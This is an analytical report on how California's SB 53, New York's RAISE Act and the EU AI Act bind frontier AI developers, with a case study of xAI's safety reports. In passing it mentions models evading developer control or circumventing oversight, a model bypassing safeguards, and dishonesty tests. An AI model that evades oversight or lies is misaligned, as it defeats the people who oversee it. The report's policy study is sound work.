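# Effects of enacted frontier AI laws on developers' safety practices, 2025–2026

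## The three laws, whom they bind and from when

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on very large collections of text, code and images. A single model can draft a contract, write software, answer questions about virology or operate a computer for a user. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model. Training at this scale takes a lot of computing power, and lawmakers have used that amount as a rough test of which models a law should cover.

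The harms at issue are rare and very large. A model might give someone expert help in making a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. By 2025 the major developers had voluntarily begun to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests for and limits such dangers in its models.

Three laws place overlapping duties on AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, applies from January 2027. The European Union AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice accompanies it.

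The American legislators knew they were regulating something companies already did. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". California's legislators objected that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. New York's legislators adopted almost the same sentence. If the best developers already did most of what the laws demand, the laws may have raised the minimum for the others, locked in existing practice, or mainly changed what companies disclose. Which of these happened depends first on whom each law binds, what it requires of them, and when it began to apply.

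### California: SB 53

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, which proposed a regulatory regime to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53, also Wiener's bill, puts that group's recommendations into law. In a committee analysis, the California State Assembly described it as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The California Legislature, in its Senate analysis, dates the amendments that gave the Act its present name and form to 5 September 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, as the Governor of California's office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than four months after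 the wording was final. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

The Act defines a foundation model as a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training by which a developer shapes a model's behaviour, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer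 has some duties under the Act, and a large one has more.

The danger the Act addresses is "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
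- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and any fall in share value. It also excludes harm that builds up over many events, such as a hundred deaths that a model contributed to in a hundred separate incidents.

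Six duties follow. The central one is the framework: a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. It has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

1. the use of national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. the thresholds by which the developer judges that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
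3. the mitigations that follow from those assessments;
4. the review of both before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. the use of outside assessors;
6. the updating of the framework;
7. the security of unreleased weights;
8. the response to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance;
10. risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

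The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, at or before release. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and the general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company that publishes a system card, the customary public report on a model's tests and safeguards, can comply by including all of this information there.

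Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which apply only if harm has already occurred.

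Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not the models are ever released to the public. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and they and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

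Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers, in addition, may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

The last duty protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them when they have reasonable cause to report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

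The Act makes a developer's own framework binding, because failing to comply with it is a violation, but nothing in this list is a safety standard. The Act does not set a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model, prescribe any test, or specify how good a safeguard must be. Suppose developer A's framework commits it to withhold any model that passes a certain test of weapons knowledge until particular safeguards are ready, while developer B's requires only a review by senior staff. If each releases an equally dangerous model without those safeguards, A has broken the law, but B probably has not, provided that it held its review. The Act also does not specify how detailed a developer's description of its "approach" must be.

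Civil penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under that clause for failing to do so.

### The European Union: Articles 53 and 55, and the code

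The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a much broader law than SB 53, and most of it concerns uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Its rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or how much revenue it has.

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, and very little of it concerns catastrophic risk. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation and hand it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model belongs to the most capable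 class.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for that most capable class. Under Article 51 a model presumptively belongs to it once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will, and may argue that its model does not belong there. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. For these models a provider must:

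- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a plan and keep to it, while Article 55 requires the company to evaluate its models, mitigate their risks and secure them, whatever its plan contains. But the European text leaves "adequate" and "state of the art" undefined, and most of the resulting documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

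The code of practice explains these terms in more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the third chapter commits to writing a safety framework and sending a Model Report on each such model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. A Model Report is more detailed than a system card.

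Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's articles bind providers whether or not they sign. Until harmonised European standards exist, a provider may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models put on the market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so for the first twelve months it could not fine a provider that ignored the duties. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

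### New York: the RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the law as later amended. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a lawyers' briefing written before the amendment, says the bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer had to test whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill forbade developers to deploy a model that created such a risk. This was a safety standard, but a vague one, because the bill did not quantify "unreasonable". A second briefing, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, also lists a yearly audit by an independent third party. Mondaq adds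 that earlier versions set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

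New York's amending bill, S. 8828, repeals the whole article and replaces it with a new one. The new definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's nearly word for word, as do the ten topics of the framework, the contents of the transparency report and the rule against misleading statements. The new article drops the "unreasonable risk" test and does not require an audit.

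Some differences remain, and most of them make New York's version the more demanding of the two:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.
- A developer that wants to file its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly needs the regulator's agreement. In California it only has to inform the regulator.
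- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. SB 53 has only "approaches".
- The regulator may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including the transmission of frameworks to the state.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General brings the case and the clause covers only large frontier developers.
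- There is no section on employees who report danger, and here New York's law is the weaker.

The regulator is a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act goes further than California's SB 53 on incident deadlines and regulatory powers, but its amended text adds almost nothing to what a developer must do to make a model safe. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a leading backer, said in the governor's December 2025 announcement (EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*) that the Act "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks SB 53, which is the better summary.

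New York also adds a registration requirement. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner after a material change, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failure to file, after notice and a hearing. It will also publish a list of developers that have filed.

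The registration duty takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a note in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a copy of the codified clause. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with registration due by 1 January, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (September 2026) incorrectly says that developers would have to register "come November", although a list in the same article gives the January date.

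The rest of the Act takes effect on the same day. The June 2025 bill would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, or 19 March 2026 counting from the governor's signature, but the amendment replaced that clause with the January date. The state already has a deputy director for the Act, the portal, and an AI enforcement unit, which the Attorney General announced on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Under the department's filing rule, internal-use summaries are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the same guide.

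Up to early December 2026, no developer had owed New York a framework, a transparency report or an incident report under the Act. Anything the Act had changed by then can only have been an anticipation effect, a change that a company makes before a law binds because it expects the law. Such an effect would be hard to see, because a company preparing for New York would mostly be doing what California had required since January. The clearest traces would be where the two laws differ, such as an internal procedure fast enough for New York's 72-hour incident report. Illinois's SB 315 complicates matters further because it also takes effect at the start of 2027, with similar requirements and an independent compliance audit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

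### Duties and dates

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | Article 53: all general-purpose models. Article 55: systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who bears the fullest duties | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, at any revenue |
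| Safety framework | Public and binding on its author | Public, "in detail", and binding on its author | Not in the Act; part of the code's safety chapter |
| Report on each model | Public transparency report at or before release | Public transparency report at or before release | Technical documentation on request and a public summary of training content; under the code, a Model Report to the AI Office |
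| Evaluation and mitigation | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | Direct duty under Article 55 |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or limb | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or limb | Without undue delay (Article 55) |
| Internal-use risk | Confidential summary, quarterly or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Confidential summary, quarterly or on a schedule the regulator accepts | No separate summary |
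| Truthful statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Fines for misleading answers to Commission requests |
| Employees who report danger | Protection from retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | No provision | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold |
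| Authorities | Cal OES; Attorney General | DIGIT; Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failure to file a disclosure statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
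| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

Timeline:

- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the original RAISE Act.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the code of practice.
- 2 August 2025: Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply to new models.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, subject to amendment.
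- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin.
- 10 November 2026: New York opens its registration portal.
- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect and registration falls due. California's annual reporting on incidents begins.
- 2 August 2027: Articles 53 and 55 begin to bind providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.
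- 1 January 2028: New York's annual reporting begins.

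## What developers did before the laws, and how to recognise an effect

To credit a law with changing a company's behaviour, one has to know what the company was already doing and what it would probably have done anyway. Mid-2025 is the best time to measure this baseline because none of the three laws applied yet.

### Promises and practice by mid-2025

By then the major developers had promised more than once to report on the safety of their models. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three such promises by Google. In July 2023 it agreed with the Biden White House to publish a report, including safety evaluation results, on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. In October 2023 it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar clause. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI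 safety summit in Seoul.

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, also signed the Seoul ones. Signatories agreed to test their models, set up safety protocols and "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" (quoted in Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*). They also agreed to explain how outsiders, if any, took part in assessing risk, and to give their home governments the details that were too sensitive to publish. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. No authority could penalise a signatory for breaking these commitments.

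Most signatories produced a framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that published one after Seoul, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Korean company Naver and xAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, also found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. The frameworks were at very different stages. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each replaced their first version with a second, while xAI had only a draft from February.

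Developers also customarily published system cards. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that in July 2025 an OpenAI researcher named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as laboratories that usually publish them. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models is an example of the better practice of the time. It describes tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and judged both models to be below the company's "High" threshold in each area. These disclosures cover most of what SB 53 later required in a large developer's transparency report.

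### Late, thin and missing reports

Companies were least likely to follow the custom when they were in a hurry. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the model an "experimental" release.

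Google published its six-page safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, three weeks after launching the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote an AI governance expert who called it "meager". In the report, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. Google published a longer report in late June.

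Some of the outside testing was also late. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google told TIME it gave the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, access to the model only after the release. Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter about the affair in August. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the Institute and other third parties had tested the model.

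OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. According to Nolan, its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. That does not show the model was safe, and CyberScoop describes tests by SplxAI, a company that probes AI systems for weaknesses, in which GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI had also published the card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing it. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's.

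xAI went furthest. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card, and it had published no safety tests for earlier versions either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed.

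California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They named no companies, but these cases fit the description. The voluntary promises were loose enough that Google could argue an experimental release did not count, and OpenAI could rank its own models and report only on the leading ones. SB 53 leaves less room for either. AGORA's copy of the text defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could still use the "experimental" argument under that exception, but it would be weak for a model that anyone could use for free. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 needs a report now depends on how much computing went into its training, which outsiders usually have to estimate.

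The direction of change is less clear. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that safety standards were falling across the industry under the pressure to be first. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Zhu cites, also found that developers were becoming less open after an early improvement. But the number of frameworks was growing, and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index credited OpenAI and Anthropic with better transparency. The baseline was probably improving for frameworks and worsening for the prompt publication of model reports.

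### Three readings and what each predicts

Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (9 July 2025) says that SB 53 would codify the companies' voluntary commitments and "establish a level playing field". The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) calls the Act "a new regulatory floor". If these descriptions are right, the companies with the worst records should improve most and the best should hardly change. A company like xAI, for instance, should begin to publish its cards on time.

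A more sceptical view is that the laws mainly formalised what the industry was already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow", and notes that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, found the requirements largely in line with its own practice. It also says that this levels the playing field, which partly supports Wiener's view. If the sceptical view is right, we would expect little change anywhere, and frameworks that follow the wording of the statute. But little change could also be an effect of the law. If reporting was getting worse before 2026 and then held steady, the law may have stopped the decline.

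Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher, arguing that safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The bill's legislative history partly supports this. A July 2025 amendment would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability. The California State Assembly described it as "a disclosure requirement only", and the enacted text omits it. If this assessment is right, developers should produce more documents, and perhaps longer ones, without adding tests, improving safeguards or delaying releases.

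One reply to the Stanford argument is that disclosure could change conduct in two ways. A company that has to state publicly how far outside evaluators took part may prefer to hire some, and a large developer that publishes a framework must then comply with it. Brookings leaves open whether the reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate", which would put little pressure on anyone.

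Wiener and the Stanford analysis would both be right if a law raised the minimum level of disclosure but left testing unchanged. Which companies changed and what they changed are therefore separate questions.

### Evidence for an effect, and other explanations

No published study appears to estimate the effect of any of the three laws directly. The closest is a comparison in Zhu's work on how companies revise their frameworks, which traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. For the eight pairs where the company published its own account of the revision, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn of each material change from that account. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes (92 of 153) in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% (160 of 239) in the five completed afterwards. Excluding additions, the share of changes that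 weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%.

Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, which seems right. Language models did much of the work of classifying the changes, and no second person classified them independently. The comparison also concerns candour about revisions, a small part of safety practice. A fuller comparison would score the frameworks before and after the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the last month before SB 53 applied, suggests that regulators could use public assessments to check frameworks against legal requirements. Repeating such an assessment would show how the texts had changed, but not how the companies behaved.

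Without a proper estimate, any judgement about the laws' effects has to rest on four kinds of evidence. The most basic is timing. A law cannot have caused a change made before anyone expected the law, but it may well have caused one made in the last weeks before a deadline. Developers could start to anticipate SB 53 on 9 July 2025, when Wiener announced its expanded form, and the legislature passed it on 13 September. Any change made before the law took effect in January 2026 is at most an anticipation effect, which becomes more plausible closer to that date. In July a company still had some reason to wait, because Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill.

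Comparing laggards with leaders also helps, because Wiener's view implies that a minimum standard should improve practices at the companies below it. But a company with no system card can only improve, and might have caught up without a law.

Comparing developers that a law binds with those it does not works poorly in practice, although it would be a stronger test in principle. Legislators set the thresholds to cover the leading companies, and the developers left out are smaller or train weaker models, so their practices would differ anyway. A better test compares practices inside one company. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk but not, say, bias or emotional dependence on chatbots. If a company's reporting on weapons and loss of control improves while its reporting on the other subjects does not, the law becomes a more likely cause.

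Finally, companies sometimes say why they changed a practice. A framework that cites a statute is good evidence that lawyers wrote or revised it with the statute in mind, but weaker evidence of whether the statute changed the tests behind it. Companies also have an interest in presenting a legal duty as a free choice, or in blaming a law for a decision that customers dislike.

Several other forces were at work in the same months:

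- Models became more capable. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began in 2025 to say that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out help to novices making biological weapons. The companies' own frameworks called for some such response, so a new safeguard in 2026 need not have a legal cause.
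- Incidents and bad publicity push companies in the same direction as a law, often faster.
- Customers want documentation. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, and its buyers may ask for a system card whether or not a state requires one.
- Competition mostly pulls the other way. If a law and a race to release arrive together, reports may look no better than before although the law did some good.
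- Other bills were pending. A company that improved its reports in autumn 2025 may have been preparing for Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, or hoping to persuade legislators that they need not act.

### xAI's reports from Grok 4 onwards

xAI is the most useful case to work through, because it started furthest behind and its documents carry dates.

| Date | xAI | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Launches Grok 4 without a system card | Wiener announces the expanded SB 53 |
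| 2 August 2025 | | EU duties begin for new models |
| 20 August 2025 | Date on the Grok 4 card and on a new Risk Management Framework | |
| 13 September 2025 | | SB 53 clears the legislature |
| 19 September 2025 | Date on the Grok 4 Fast card | |
| 29 September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 17 November 2025 | Date on the Grok 4.1 card | |
| End of December 2025 | Publishes a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | |
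| 1 January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| 7 April 2026 | Date on the Grok 4.20 card | |

Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) confirms when the bill was revived, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) confirms when it passed.

The timing is evidence against SB 53 being the main cause of the first card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August, six weeks after the model's launch but more than three weeks before the bill passed and over four months before it took effect. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed before Newsom signed the bill, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) before the Act applied. If the dates on these two later cards match the launches, xAI was publishing on time before the law required it to. The EU rules' start date fits the August card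 better, but Grok 4 was already on sale by then, so it probably fell under the later deadline for older models. The EU rules also don't require a public card.

xAI gave no legal reason at that stage either. In the Grok 4 card, it said it was following its own Risk Management Framework, which xAI (2025) presents as its approach to significant risks from its models. The Grok 4.1 card refers to the same framework.

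xAI had plenty of other reasons to publish the card. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) reports that Grok had praised Hitler the day before Grok 4's launch and that Musk's team did not mention it in an hour-long demonstration. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the missing card. Microsoft states on the *Grok 4* page of its model catalogue for business customers that it found the model less aligned than others it offered, and it refers buyers to xAI's card. xAI had also been in breach of its Seoul promise, as most readers would understand it, since the launch. Any of these could account for the August card, and the pending bill may have added to them, but we cannot tell from the dates which of them led xAI to publish.

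In its December framework, by contrast, xAI (2025) states that the document "complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". The new title resembles the statute's term, "frontier AI framework". On the first of the statute's ten topics, standards and best practice, xAI (2025) refers to guidance from the US standards agency NIST, an ISO standard and the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The timing, the stated reason and the wording all suggest that the law influenced the framework.

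The law's effect on substance is less clear. Zhu found nine material changes between the August and December versions: five added commitments, three strengthened existing ones, and one weakened a commitment. The revision from February to August, when no such duty applied, had 34 material changes, half of which weakened or removed commitments. So the December revision was small but mostly in the direction SB 53's supporters would want.

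xAI's safety practices were weak at first. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August text, points out that to address misalignment, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie, before deployment. The critic argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that the framework reduces risk very little. In November xAI described Grok 4.1's safety testing as "largely similar" to Grok 4's. By April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) cited the new framework as the basis for its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

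xAI changed more than the leading companies needed to, which fits a raised minimum. But it began to publish cards before SB 53 passed, and the clearest mark that the law left by the end of 2025 was on the text of its framework, which fits the disclosure reading better. There is no comparable company outside the law's reach to show whether xAI would have kept up the habit without it. Its earlier record gives some reason for doubt, since it had signed the Seoul commitments fourteen months before it released Grok 4 with no report at all.

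## The duty to publish a safety framework

The largest American developers had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the duty to publish one could do little to lead developers to publish their first. It could still change what the frameworks cover and how firmly they commit the company. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each wrote a framework with a law in mind, and Anthropic and OpenAI also kept their older voluntary policies.

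### What a framework has to contain

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to ten topics, including the thresholds they use and the risks of using their models in-house. The EU code is more prescriptive because it calls for a procedure that ends in a decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable.

A useful guide to the difference is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer and marked which passages derive from the code and which from SB 53. On METR's reading, a company that follows the code takes these steps:

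1. It assesses four risks for every model: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. It also looks for other risks specific to the model.
2. For each risk it defines tiers of capability, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and describes the safeguards that each tier requires.
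3. It estimates when its models may reach the higher tiers.
4. It runs light tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. For its most capable models it repeats the full assessment every six months, with some exceptions.
5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if it is.

The code's Measure 4.2, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), applies that last decision to a model's development and use as well as its release. SB 53 requires no such decision. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out manipulation, so a company that adds manipulation to its framework is probably not doing so to comply with SB 53.

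SB 53 also adds some requirements to those in the code. METR wrote its example framework in August 2025 and revised it in November, after Governor Newsom had signed the Act. The November version adds a changelog and a section on reports about internal use, and it cites SB 53's clause on national and international standards.

The two regimes also differ in who can read the framework. California requires the company to publish it. Under the code, the company sends it to the AI Office, and METR's example provides for publishing summaries only "as necessary". A signatory could therefore satisfy the AI Office with a framework that no one else outside the company has seen.

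METR intended its example to satisfy both laws, but says it does not believe that the example reduces risks to acceptable levels or represents what METR would recommend if there were no regulations to meet.

### Which developers published, and when

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions of safety frameworks in use in the autumn before SB 53 applied. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also has a panel of seven experts grade companies twice a year. The table shows those earlier versions alongside the later documents and the safety framework grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

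| Developer | Published framework in autumn 2025 | New or revised framework by mid-2026 | Grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Updated | C |
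| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Updated | C- |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 2025, rewritten June 2026) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | None | D- |
| Z.ai | None | None | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | None | F |
| Mistral | None | None | F |

Microsoft and Amazon are not in the index. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, includes both among the twelve companies with a published policy.

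All the companies in the upper half of the table had a framework before the law required one. We have found no company that published its first framework because of SB 53. The Act seems to have had very little effect on whether companies have a framework at all.

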